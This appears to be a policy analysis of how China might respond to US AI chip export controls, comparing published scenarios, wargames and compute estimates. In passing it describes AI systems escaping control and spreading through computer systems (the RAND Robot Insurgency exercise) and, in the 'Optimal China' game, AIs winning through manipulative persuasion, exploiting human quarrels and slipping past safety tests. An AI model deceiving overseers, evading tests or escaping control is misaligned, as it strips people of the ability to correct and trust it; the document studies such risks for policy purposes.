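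China does surprisingly little in the first scenario. The government supports its chipmakers, which stay years behind, and smugglers face well-funded enforcement. An American company makes a big advance in 2028 that China doesn't match until 2029 or 2030. Anthropic expects the American advantage to deter aggression and give Washington leverage over Beijing on AI governance and trade. In this scenario, China doesn't start a national project, steal model weights or move against Taiwan. In AI 2027, a much smaller gap leads Beijing to consider all three, and the American government sees no reason to negotiate because it is winning. Anthropic may be right that a very large lead would deter China, but its scenario skips the period before that lead exists, when Beijing sees it coming.

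In the second scenario, China gets by on licensed, smuggled and rented American chips. This frees its own older chips for export. Huawei and Alibaba data centres spread around the world, especially in poorer countries, and offer cheap models that are good enough for many customers. At home, the state pushes AI into the economy and the military so quickly that China gets more out of slightly weaker models. Chinese hackers break into more infrastructure in the United States and most other countries. Anthropic also worries that companies in such a close race would release models faster and with fewer safety checks.

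Anthropic warns in its introduction of China "even overtaking America", but in its bad scenario for 2028, Chinese models are still a few months behind. Anthropic thinks the gap is roughly the same today.

Unlike most scenarios, these two compare a world where China is denied chips with one where it can get them. But in the first, Washington also disrupts distillation and gets American companies and agencies to adopt AI faster, so the comparison can't show how much the chips matter on their own. Some of the premises are also out of date. Since May, American regulators have moved against remote access, and Nvidia has stopped shipping H200s to China, whose government mostly refused them anyway. In the second scenario, China would now have to rely more on smuggling and distillation.

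*What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, supports Anthropic's view that the American lead is currently months rather than years. According to the paper, chip limits make it harder for China to train the best models, while distillation makes it easier. Chinese readers may see the scenarios less as analysis than as part of American policy. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai mentions them alongside a House bill to align allied controls on chipmaking equipment.

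### Enough chips in one place

Barath Harithas wrote CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* partly from the viewpoint of a Chinese planner who expects chips to stay scarce. He forecast that at the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips and China about 4.6 million. About 2.7 million of China's would be chips modified for the Chinese market to satisfy American rules, and 1.9 million would come from Huawei. (One of his headings gives China 4.8 million, but his figures for the two groups add up to 4.59 million.) The count leaves out smuggled chips and those that China rents abroad.

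Counting chips this way overstates China's computing power. The total includes 3.8 million chips that are either Huawei's or in the same class as Nvidia's H20. By Nvidia's published specifications, an H20 has about 15 per cent of an H100's processing power. If Huawei's chips have 40 per cent, as AI 2027 assumes, the 3.8 million chips would have the processing power of about 1 million H100s.

Harithas thinks China's total number of chips matters less than whether it can gather enough for one laboratory to match the best American one. The largest American training run he mentions used about 100,000 chips. He thinks China could match that and keep up as clusters grow to 300,000 or 500,000 chips, and perhaps a million. The claim about 100,000 holds even if China uses weaker chips, since matching 100,000 H100s would take roughly 670,000 H20s, about a third of the chips of that class in his count.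 Matching a million H100s would be much harder because it would take more than half of China's stock. In AI 2027, a determined government needs most of a year to pool about half of the country's chips.

Harithas's planner has four tasks:

- **Simplify the bureaucracy.** Beijing started on this in 2023, when it gave the overloaded science ministry a narrower job and put a new party commission above it.
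- **Gather chips in very large clusters.** One laboratory can then train a model on the same scale as the Americans.
- **Hide the results.** China might put a data centre at an aluminium smelter or near a large dam, where its power use would look normal. Washington might then learn of a big advance one or two years late.
- **Go round the machines it can't buy.** China could try new chip materials, spread training over several sites or look for algorithms that need less compute.

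Harithas suspects that even China's public targets may be part of the deception. China wanted its national computing network to reach 300 exaflops by 2025 (an exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second). He estimates that five big American developers had about 8,840 exaflops at the end of 2024, nearly 30 times as much. With a target of 300, China would appear ambitious without alarming Washington.

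On this account, the controls fail at first but work later. China can match today's training runs with a mix of smuggled, weakened and domestic chips. By 2030, though, a single model may need millions of chips, and that mix won't provide enough unless China has found another way by then.

The argument is weaker if AI does much of the research, because a lab then needs chips for far more than its biggest training run. In AI 2027, China's pooled project falls behind for this reason.

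### An all-out Chinese effort

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, the China chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that China's leaders would "wake up" to AGI once they saw AI automating software engineering and earning enormous revenues. He expected them to then make an extraordinary effort to compete by outbuilding the United States and stealing its algorithms.

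Aschenbrenner called the chip controls "a huge deal", but he thought China could afford the extra costs they imposed. It could already make chips with a 7-nanometre process, the generation Nvidia used for its A100. Huawei's version cost only two to three times as much for the same performance. By his figures, manufacturing makes up less than 20 per cent of the price of an Nvidia chip, and chips make up 50 to 60 per cent of the cost of a data centre. Even if manufacturing cost three times as much, a data centre would therefore cost less than a quarter more, provided the seller made the same profit on each chip.

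He expected electricity to limit the largest clusters more than chips would. China had the advantage in electricity, having built roughly as much generating capacity in ten years as the United States has in total.

He credited better algorithms with at least half of AI progress. He thought the American lead in algorithms might soon help as much as a cluster 10 or even 100 times larger. But he considered security at American companies so poor that China could take the key ideas, many of which someone could explain in an hour's phone call. China might also steal the weights of an automated AI researcher and use them to speed up its own research. If it then took fewer precautions than the Americans, it could reach superintelligence first.

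So far, Aschenbrenner looks too optimistic about China's chips. The problem has been quantity, as Huawei's output is only a few per cent of Nvidia's, according to an estimate Anthropic cites. But he did say that nobody knew how many 7-nanometre chips China could make, and he gave China "a few years" to reach large scale, of which only two have passed.

Aschenbrenner had little hope for a treaty between equals. Cold War arms control left both sides with thousands of warheads, so neither would have gained much by secretly building a few more. But if a few months' lead in AI is decisive, a cheater would gain a great deal. He therefore wanted the United States and its allies to get about two years ahead, which would leave time for safety work that a two-month lead would not.

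Once America was clearly going to win, it would offer China a deal. China would accept rules against the spread of dangerous AI in return for a promise not to interfere in its affairs and a share of the peaceful benefits. He thought China would agree because it would know it had lost. He also wanted the deal to give China an alternative to a last-ditch attack on the American project.

### Sabotage instead of catching up

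Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang built a theory of deterrence around such attacks in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt once ran Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They call their theory Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If a government's rival is close to superintelligence, the rival might lose control of its AI and endanger every country, or keep control and dominate the rest. Either risk gives the trailing government a reason to interfere. If each side knows that the other would do so, neither should dare to rush ahead.

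*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes this threat of sabotage as one of several possible futures, and perhaps the default. The attacks could start with hacking and with corrupting the rival's models. At the extreme, a country could destroy data centres or the chip supply chain, which in America's case runs through Taiwan. If the threat is convincing, neither country needs to carry it out, and AI in both stays less capable than it otherwise would be.

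China can do some of this without advanced chips. According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), American data centres depend on Chinese-made components, many of which China could tamper with for surveillance or sabotage. Making the components in the United States would take years.

Chip controls can't prevent this response, and they may encourage it. They help to keep China behind, which gives it a motive, and they keep its stock of chips small, so it has less to lose if both sides start attacking data centres. However, China might value its chips more if it has few of them. Hiding data centres, as Harithas expects China to do, would also upset the balance of deterrence, because America can't threaten a site it doesn't know about.

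A government would take such risks only if it thought a rival's superintelligence was extremely dangerous. Aschenbrenner thought superintelligence could find and destroy a country's nuclear forces, in which case the trailing country would be fighting for its survival. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) includes a strong reply from the political scientist James Fearon. He argues that a defender can use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep them off computer networks, and that the attacker could never test such a complicated strike beforehand. If he is right, China would keep its nuclear deterrent however far it fell behind in AI.

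But in the same collection, Karl Mueller points out that even a mistaken fear of a disarming strike could provoke an attack. The leading country could protect its facilities so well that an attack looks pointless, threaten to retaliate, or offer something that makes peace more attractive, such as shared technology. Threats work badly against covert sabotage because the victim may not know whom to punish.

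### AI 2040: a deal that gives up the lead

AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, has since published *AI 2040*, a scenario it would like to happen. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race, and superintelligence doesn't arrive until 2040. It would have come in 2030 if the two governments hadn't acted, according to the announcement by Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026). Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview with Kokotajlo, describe the agreement as a verified ban on runaway intelligence explosions, in which AI improves AI faster and faster. Thomas Larsen, quoted in Axios' *First look* (2026), wants to spread development over "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year.

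Under the deal, companies publish all their AI research, and dozens of them around the world catch up with the leaders. The countries also deliberately enter a state of "mutually assured compute destruction", in which a country that breaks the deal could lose its AI chips. This closely resembles Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's theory.

This is nearly the opposite of Anthropic's plan, which is for America to use a large lead to get good terms from China. The AI 2027 team wants America to give up much of its lead so that China has much less reason to steal, rush or attack. Publishing the research may also make the deal easier to check, because there would be fewer secrets to protect from inspectors. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in Kreps and colleagues' collection that inspectors of military AI would have to look into a country's military and economic secrets.

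The deal is a recommendation, but China's response to it is meant as a prediction. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that America makes only good choices in the scenario, while other countries behave naturally and try to thwart the plan when they have reason to. The team has written supplements on secret AI projects and on the decline of the deal, so it doesn't expect everyone to comply. The deal also needs an American government willing to offer it while America is ahead, which AI 2027 lacked.

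### What produces the differences

| Scenario | Assumed Chinese compute | Main Chinese response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 | 10% of the world total in one project, against 15–20% for the top US company (AI Futures Project's later estimate) | Pools chips, steals a model, then seeks a treaty | AIs take over, or America wins |
| Anthropic, scenario one | About one-eleventh of America's | Supports its own chipmakers | China 12–24 months behind and falling further back |
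| Anthropic, scenario two | Weak domestic supply, plus licensed, smuggled and rented US chips | Distils US models, adopts AI quickly, exports cheap systems | China a few months behind, with growing influence abroad |
| CSIS | 4.6 million accelerators, against 14.3 million | Pools and hides chips, looks for other routes | Near-parity at first, then decline unless another route works |
| Situational Awareness | Plenty of 7-nanometre chips within a few years, and more power than America | Builds on a huge scale, steals algorithms or weights | A tight race, or a deal on American terms if US security improves |
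| Superintelligence Strategy | Any amount that leaves China behind | Threatens or carries out sabotage | Both sides hold back, or attacks escalate |
| AI Futures Project, AI 2040 | Under a verified deal from 2029 | Agrees to slow down | Superintelligence delayed until 2040 |

The scenarios differ on how much compute will get past the controls. Anthropic thinks Washington can close most of the gaps, Harithas thinks China can rely on them for several years, and Aschenbrenner thought domestic chips would be good enough. Views also differ on whether denial makes China build its own chips faster. Anthropic sees little evidence that those chips will challenge America's, but the officials who allowed H200 sales seem to have worried that they would. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* lists five assumptions behind American AI policy that could prove wrong, including that controls will throttle China's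 own chip production.

New factories take years to build, so their importance depends on how quickly AI automates AI research. If that happens slowly, China has time to build factories and power stations, and a lead of a few months isn't decisive. If it happens quickly, a chip shortage this year leads to worse algorithms next year, and only fast responses matter: pooling, theft, distillation, sabotage or a deal.

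Zvi reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that many forecasters recently shortened their timelines in response to a report by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. He puts the chance that AI can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent, lower than the AI Futures Project's estimate. On these shorter timelines, AI 2027's original dates look much less premature than they did early in the year, and a deal in 2029 would come too late.

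China's response may depend most on how much Beijing believes in AGI. Chan (2026), of the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers want to use AI to improve a wide range of industries and services, and aren't aiming for AGI. A government with that goal would probably respond to a chip shortage much as China does in Anthropic's second scenario, by spreading good-enough models as widely as possible. It would have little reason to attack a data centre or accept intrusive inspections. The storylines with large-scale theft, sabotage or a treaty all depend on Beijing changing its mind about AGI in time.

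Aschenbrenner saw that diplomacy would be hard because once both governments take AGI seriously enough to worry about safety, they also understand what they would lose by falling behind. Anthropic's first scenario is most plausible if Beijing doesn't take AGI seriously until the American lead is too large to challenge. If China's leaders become convinced while that lead is still growing, and Washington has cut off their access to chips and models, they have much stronger reasons to bargain or to threaten the American project.

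## Wargames: what players of China do when chips are scarce

Four groups have published wargame results that are relevant to chips: the academics behind a game called Intelligence Rising, the nonprofit research organisation RAND, AI Futures Project, and a team that used language models in place of people. They assign the role of China in very different ways, and RAND has no one play it.

### Intelligence Rising: moves on Taiwan

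Academics have been developing Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game with cards and dice, since 2019, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025). Participants play government leaders and company executives as AI becomes more powerful.

When the team published a paper on its games in October 2024, its facilitators had overseen 43 of them in four years. The researchers asked the facilitators which storylines, strategies and habits recurred, and sorted the answers into twelve groups. The findings therefore depend on the facilitators' memories of the games.

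In about a third of the most recent games, compute was the leading factor in China's moves on Taiwan. Those moves went as far as seizing TSMC's factories.

A third is a high share for a move that could start a war between nuclear powers, but the figure is hard to interpret. It covers games in which China moved on Taiwan mainly because of compute, and doesn't show how often China moved for other reasons. It also doesn't show how often China was just as short of chips and left Taiwan alone, which would be the most useful number for judging whether scarcity leads to force. The share may also be too high, because a facilitator will remember a game in which China seized a chip factory better than one in which it built its own.

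The restriction to recent games also matters. A player in 2019 had probably never thought about where AI chips come from, but by 2024 the press had been covering the chip controls for two years. If compute came up less often in the early games, that coverage may partly explain the increase.

China could have two reasons to move against Taiwan over compute. It might want to use the chip factories, which makes sense only if they can keep running under Chinese control without help from the Dutch and Japanese companies that supply their equipment. Someone has to decide during the game whether they can, and a generous ruling makes invasion a solution to the chip shortage. Or China might want to deprive the Americans of chips, which it could do even if the factories were destroyed. Chip controls strengthen both motives. They create the shortage that makes the factories worth taking, and they reduce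 what China loses if the factories stop, because it was already getting few of their chips. A designer who rules that captured factories don't work removes only the first motive.

The facilitators' conclusions help explain why players end up there. They found that the power to steer AI is very unequally distributed, partly because the leading models need so much compute, and that cooperation is a major challenge. A player who is short of compute and can't find partners has few attractive moves left. But these conclusions partly reflect the game's design, since the designers chose how much compute the leading models need.

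Axios takes the project's results as support for the common worry that runaway competition will lead people to recklessly adopt unsafe technology. This claim is about all the players, and it probably has firmer support than the figure on Taiwan, because a facilitator can see companies and governments racing in almost any session.

### RAND: nobody plays China

In RAND's Day After AGI exercises, 10 to 16 people meet for two hours, without preparation, and deal with a crisis over two turns. They usually play the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis, and a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. Each player represents the interests of a department but doesn't have to imitate anyone who has run it.

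*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of the exercise most closely related to chips. In the first turn, players learn from American intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company asks the government for direct support because it has passed a performance threshold it claims is AGI.

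The designers decided before play began that China would race, so all six runs share the same assumption about China. Each session had 10 to 16 players, so between 60 and 96 people reacted to that assumption. Their reactions are evidence about how Americans with relevant experience think.

Those players first had to decide whether to believe the timetable. The $200 billion is evidence of China's resolve, but it will produce AGI within a year only if China can turn the money into working chips in time, which chip controls are meant to prevent. An official who thinks the controls work should be much less alarmed by the announcement than one who thinks China can evade them. Predd and colleagues report that players wanted the government to be able to check such technical claims, whether they came from China or the American company.

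The players also debated what was holding American companies back. They often recommended more investment and looser energy regulation, and some suggested giving AI companies access to sensitive or even classified data.

The players disagreed most about how much being the first country to reach AGI would be worth. Those who thought it would bring a lasting advantage wanted an aggressive response, which would mean bypassing the government's normal procedures. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about AI's danger to humanity wanted to slow China down or speed America up. Those who worried more about safety would have given up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing.

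This matters for chip denial because the United States responds in turn to what China does. Suppose Beijing reacts to tighter controls by announcing a crash programme. If the president listens to the first kind of official, Washington tightens the controls again, which gives Beijing even more reason to hurry. If the president listens to the second kind, the same announcement might start talks. *Two Moonshots* gives some idea of how Washington would react, but its designers would need to have people play China to learn how Beijing would.

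China has an even smaller part in the second after-action report, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025). In the first turn, a huge cyberattack hits the United States, and the government can't tell who is responsible. About a week later in game time, players learn that the attack came from AI agents that have escaped control and are spreading through the world's computer systems.

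In the first turn, the suspects included China, terrorists and a rogue AI. Players who blamed different suspects made incompatible recommendations. Across the four runs, players kept asking for a faster way to identify the attacker.

The scenario contains no chip shortage, but it is relevant to theft and sabotage, two covert responses that a shortage might provoke. An American government that expects China to try either is likely to suspect China when something goes wrong, even if an AI caused it. These runs couldn't show how China would respond to a false accusation, because nobody played China.

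Girven, introducing the series in the RAND team's newsletter, says the exercises aim for preparedness rather than prediction. Smith and colleagues expect American policy on AGI to develop mostly through crises, so they use the games to find out which questions officials would ask, and which capabilities and plans they would wish they had. They say that judging which policies are best would take many more runs of each scenario. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, a later report in the series, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) recommend better biological surveillance and more counterintelligence, again to prepare the United States.

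### "Optimal China": a cautious government with little to offer

In most of AI Futures Project's tabletop games, the person playing China tries to behave as the real government would. In one game, which a participant called "Optimal China", the organisers instead made the Chinese leadership very competent and determined to prevent both an AI takeover and American dominance through AI. The American companies, Europe and the other players behaved as people normally expect them to. Another player controlled the AIs, whose goals were drawn at random from a set that included misaligned ones.

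The participant had earlier played a version with the roles reversed, in which a cautious and competent American government led the push for a pause. Humans won that game easily because the pause happened, but the AIs easily won "Optimal China".

The participant blames China's lack of leverage, caused by America's advantage in compute and greater influence abroad. China was ahead on safety and devoted all its resources to closing the compute gap, but it still had nothing to offer an American government and a leading company that didn't care about the risk of a takeover. When America proposed the pause in the earlier game, China was happy to accept almost any terms that gave it a share of the future. It made a counterproposal, but even an economic partner like Brazil was afraid to back it against the United States.

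To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the American government values winning the race at 100, an equal split under a pause at 50, and losing or an AI takeover at 0. If it is sure of beating China and puts the risk of takeover at 10 per cent, racing has an expected value of 90, so it will refuse the split. China expects to get nothing from the race, so it will accept almost any deal.

The American answer would change if the government came to believe that the risk of takeover was above 50 per cent, because racing would then be worth less than the split. It would also change if China caught up, because with an even chance of winning and the same 10 per cent risk, racing is worth only 45 to the Americans. Chip denial makes it harder for China to catch up, which makes China keener on a deal and the United States less keen. A shortage of chips could therefore lead China to ask for a pause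 and the United States to refuse.

All of this comes from one participant's account of one game. The game took place under the Chatham House rule, which stops participants from revealing who else took part, and the participant doesn't say which role they played. Daniel Kokotajlo thought China could have played more aggressively. The game starts only about nine months before superintelligence, so China had very little time, and an earlier push for a deal might have gone better.

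The failed pause was only one reason the AIs won. They were also extremely persuasive, and everyone important had AI advisers, so they could exploit any quarrel between humans. The American companies missed the problem because their safety tests were designed to catch blatant misbehaviour, which this AI avoided. If the AIs had been less persuasive or the tests better, China might have fared better even without a pause.

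The result isn't independent support for AI 2027, either, because people who share a view of compute are likely to get similar results from writing a story and running a game. In the game, the leading company's AIs made up about 20 per cent of the world's AI population at the start and slightly more than half at one point. In AI 2027's second ending, OpenBrain's share of world compute rises from 20 to 50 per cent.

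In the game, missiles with conventional warheads destroyed data centres and much of the world's stock of AI chips, which immediately made Taiwan more important. This lesson holds whoever is right about compute shares, because new chips matter more when fewer old ones are left. Suppose the world has 100 units of compute and Taiwan's factories add five each month, or 5 per cent of the stock. If strikes destroy 60 units, the same output is 12.5 per cent of what remains, and whoever receives it catches up much faster. So attacks on data centres, which some deterrence theorists imagine as an alternative to a wider war, could make Taiwan more worth fighting over.

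### GPS-Bench: language models in every seat

*GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to play all the parts. Its software gives each model a role based on public records and lets the resulting agents exchange messages and make offers. One case study, on the chip controls of October 2022, has 13 agents, including the American and Chinese governments, Nvidia, the leading American AI companies, Chinese chipmakers and AI labs, TSMC, Taiwan, the European Union and India. The agents ran on two Chinese models, DeepSeek-V3 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, so Chinese models also played the American government.

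In the first part, the agents argued about the controls for ten rounds. The two American political agents wanted to expand them. The EU, India and companies on both sides wanted "calibration", meaning looser limits. The agents for China's government and for Taiwan wanted to keep the controls as they were. The controls gave China's agent a reason to demand self-reliance, and Taiwan is safer while the world can't do without its factories.

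This is a surprising position for the government the controls targeted, and it is close to what Beijing later did when it left the H200s waiting in Hong Kong. This is the only exercise here in which China might turn chips down. But the agent wasn't entirely consistent, because it also joined Chinese companies in lobbying Nvidia. Chinese officials had been calling for self-reliance long before 2022, so a model could produce this position by repeating their speeches.

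Hardly any agents changed position. One of 370 moves led to a change with DeepSeek's model, and 13 of 390 did with Qwen. The agents directed much of their effort at other agents that already agreed with them.

Le and colleagues then let the agents do more than argue. Each agent named the move it would make alone, and after that the agents could propose joint projects for others to accept, reject or amend. Over six rounds they formed 77 coalitions, and none included both an American and a Chinese member. They split into two groups instead:

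- **The Western group** planned a chip factory in Arizona that would exclude China, a packaging line shared with Taiwan, and a system of graded limits on older chipmaking machines. The countries in between joined this side.
- **The Chinese group** set up a $50 billion national chip fund, a $20 billion fund for AI processors, and a shared effort on open models.

Of the five responses, this is closest to racing harder, with some pooling. Chinese companies and American chip sellers had wanted the same thing when they were only arguing, but they did not go on to act together.

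In another version, the instructions required each agent to include a rival as a partner. This time 37 of the 72 coalitions had members from both sides. The agents agreed to let both sides verify and freely trade a class of less powerful chips, to exempt older types of chip from the controls, and to create a joint research fund. China would get access to markets in return for ending its retaliation. Some deals exchanged compute for safety measures. No deal included the most advanced chips.

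The jump from none to 37 happened because the agents were instructed to form coalitions with rivals. Le and colleagues say in their main text that the contrast is a property of the instruction, though in their appendix they go further and call the division a preference. The content of the deals may be more useful, since it shows what each side could plausibly offer. China's offers go beyond compute. It can also end its own restrictions, such as the limits on gallium and germanium exports that it introduced in 2023. A game that measures leverage mainly in chips, as "Optimal China" seems to have done, will make China look weaker than one that counts these materials.

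The wider project's tests on past AI policies give stronger reasons to doubt how well such agents predict anything. The project had language models judge whether each policy helped or harmed the people and organisations it affected. A single model considering all of them together scored 0.77 on a scale from 0 to 1. Separate agents, each considering only its own interests, scored 0.65, or 0.70 after three rounds of messages. Splitting the problem among agents made the predictions worse, and the messages recovered less than half of the loss. The agents show who might bargain with whom, but those tests don't measure whether the bargains are realistic.

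In the case study, the agent for the American government, acting alone, chose to extend the controls to the A800 and H800, slower chips that Nvidia designed for China. After Nvidia's agent offered it data and help with allies, it agreed to calibrate the controls instead. The real government extended the controls to those chips in October 2023, as the agent had originally chosen to do.

The models may also have learned what happened next from their training data, which runs to about 2024. Removing later events from an agent's instructions doesn't remove them from the model, so a Chinese agent that responds to the controls by funding domestic chips may simply be repeating what China did. AI 2027 and AI 2040 are also among the sources for the agents' roles, though Le and colleagues give them less weight than the historical record.

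The format leaves out two of the five responses, theft and military force. Neither is among the 15 kinds of action the project uses to classify what actors do, which include complying, lobbying, building, funding and restricting. In the coalition rounds, the agents are asked for joint projects and deals. So the fact that these agents never stole a model or blockaded Taiwan is no evidence that China wouldn't.

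### What the rules reward

| Exercise | Who decides for China | Runs | Compute | What China does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Rising | Human players | 43 by October 2024 | A major source of power | Moves on Taiwan, mainly over compute, in about a third of the most recent games |
| RAND, Two Moonshots | The designers | 6 | Left for players to judge | Starts a $200 billion AGI programme |
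| RAND, Robot Insurgency | The designers | 4 | Not central | Comes under suspicion for an attack by rogue AIs |
| AI Futures Project, "Optimal China" | A human player in a cautious role | 1 | The US is well ahead | Tries to close the gap and to secure a pause, and fails |
| GPS-Bench | Two language models | One case study, several versions | The controls of October 2022 | Builds its own industry, and deals with rivals when instructed to |

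"Optimal China" starts about nine months before superintelligence, too late for new chip factories to help. GPS-Bench has no such deadline, and its Chinese agents put their money into domestic chips. Whether China acts patiently or desperately may depend largely on how soon the designer expects superintelligence.

How a game treats Taiwan matters just as much. A designer who makes compute the main source of power, gives China little of it, and puts the world's best chip factories just across the strait in Taiwan has almost decided that the China player will invade, especially if the game ends before China suffers the consequences.

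None of the four groups seems to have run its game with chips freely available to China. The closest comparison is AI Futures Project's pair of games, which varied which government was cautious but kept the American lead in compute. Those games help explain who can obtain a pause, but they can't show what China would do with more chips.

Testing whether chip scarcity makes China more likely to move on Taiwan over compute would take many games. If China did so in a third of games when chips were scarce and a sixth when they were plentiful, researchers would need about 100 games of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. With human players, Intelligence Rising took four years to reach 43 games. Language models could play 200 games quickly, and Le and colleagues' software could probably run a version without the 2022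 controls, but the results would only show how the models play China.

Smaller changes to the rules would still be worth trying. Designers could make captured factories useless. If players moved against Taiwan anyway, getting chips couldn't be their reason. Designers could also make China's own factories grow faster, in which case some players might decide to wait. Or they could let China buy slightly outdated American chips, as it could for most of 2026, to see whether anyone playing Beijing thinks of refusing them.

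## Does China have enough compute to pool, and is it pooling it?

In AI 2027, China has 3 million H100-equivalents in mid-2026, and by the end of the year a single state-led project is using almost half of the country's compute. The figure for total compute was a good guess. No such project seems to exist, although the Chinese government is building and ordering several things that look a bit like it.

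### Counting the chips

In April 2026 ChinaTalk estimated China's compute by adding up every way of getting it:

| Source | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 193,500–1.35 million |
| Domestic chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Remote access | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

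The figure for legal imports is the most reliable because Nvidia and the other sellers are public companies that report their sales. It includes almost 1.5 million H20s, which add only 224,000 H100-equivalents. For smuggling and remote access, ChinaTalk ran many thousands of simulations with random values for the unknown quantities to see how widely the results varied. A companion article estimated how much compute China's AI companies need for their models and customers, and again arrived at about 2.8 million. The match is a little reassuring, but the demand estimate involved even more guesswork, and ChinaTalk claims only that its supply estimate is right within a factor of ten.

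Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts smuggling higher, at 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. It estimates the number in two ways. The first starts with indictments and press investigations, which describe almost 300,000 H100-equivalents that went missing or were diverted, nearly 90 per cent of them in two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed. Epoch AI discounted the allegations that might be wrong, then scaled up for undetected smuggling, guessing that about a quarter is detected. The second multiplies the number of grey-market sellers in China by how much each one sells. The two results were 530,000 and 700,000, which is close given how uncertain the inputs are.

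A single news story can change estimates like these a lot. ChinaTalk raised its figure for 2025 alone from 240,000 to 312,000 when it added the Supermicro case. Customs records give the estimates some independent support. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China.

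With Epoch AI's figure for smuggling instead of ChinaTalk's, China's total is about 3 million chips, the same as in AI 2027. But Chinese companies rent a third of those chips abroad. According to *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, AI 2027's compute forecast covered domestic production, smuggling and legal purchases. China's total from those three sources is about 2 million.

Most of the data behind the 2 million figure run only to the end of 2025, and the stock has grown quickly since. In October 2026 the Institute for Progress estimated China's total at 4.6 million for 2026 and 8.8 million for 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. About 1 million of the 2026 total is rented, which leaves about 3.6 million in China. AI 2027's figure of 3 million for mid-2026 therefore looks reasonable.

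Chinese officials' own count of the country's AI compute was 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025, according to Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026), and 2.59 million by the end of September 2026, according to 24 Chasa's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* (2026). An H100 delivers about one petaflop in 16-bit arithmetic and two in 8-bit, and neither report says which the officials count. If they count 16-bit petaflops, China had the equivalent of 1.6 million H100s and then 2.6 million, slightly below the outside estimates for chips on Chinese soil. Smuggled chips could explain the difference, since their owners have little reason to report them.

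China's share of the world's compute is probably falling even though its stock is growing. ChinaTalk used a world total of 20 million H100-equivalents in April, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to ship another 23 million during 2026. Together these make at least 43 million, and China's 4.6 million, including rented chips, is less than 11 per cent of that. In AI 2027, China's share falls from 12 to 10 per cent by August 2027.

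### Huawei's shortage of memory

By Epoch AI's median estimate, Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025. Those chips would amount to 880,000 H100-equivalents, which is less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's output and close to AI 2027's figure of 800,000.

The main limit is high-bandwidth memory, and Epoch AI divides Huawei's 2026 output by where the memory comes from:

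| Chips | Memory |
|---|---|
| 750,000 | A slower type that Chinese factories can make in quantity |
| 430,000 | High-bandwidth memory from a stockpile of Samsung parts, or smuggled in 2025 |
| 240,000 | Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory |
| 80,000 | Newly smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

Only about a sixth of the chips use high-bandwidth memory that China made itself. This memory is slower, so it is better suited to chips that read a user's prompt, which takes a lot of calculation, than to chips that write the answer, which have to fetch the model's weights from memory repeatedly. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year.

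Epoch AI estimates that Huawei could stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's output through 2028 if it used only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, even though China's memory makers are expanding quickly. Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, and Epoch AI expects that to fall to 11 times in 2028. But by then Nvidia's chips will also get about nine times as much computing power out of each gigabyte as Huawei's, which makes the overall gap about 100 to 1. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's entire domestic supply of this memory in 2028, it would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's output.

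China has therefore given up a lot of computing power by turning down American chips. The 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong have as much processing power as all the chips Huawei will make in about eight months. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029.

DeepSeek has been training its next flagship model, V5, on Huawei's chips, according to a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times. The result should soon make it clearer whether those chips can train a leading model. Huawei makes up for weak chips by linking many of them, and its CloudMatrix system rivals one of Nvidia's best on some measures. But CloudMatrix uses 384 chips where Nvidia's system uses 72, and it costs $8 million, according to The Straits Times. Linking more chips makes the system faster,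 but it also worsens China's chip shortage.

### What the November rule has done so far

Estimates of the share of Chinese AI compute rented abroad before the rule range from about a fifth to more than a third. Hutong Research's figure is 30 per cent, and the Institute for Progress's numbers imply 22 per cent. ChinaTalk lowered its estimate from over a third in April to a fifth in November, when it adopted a new model of Chinese compute.

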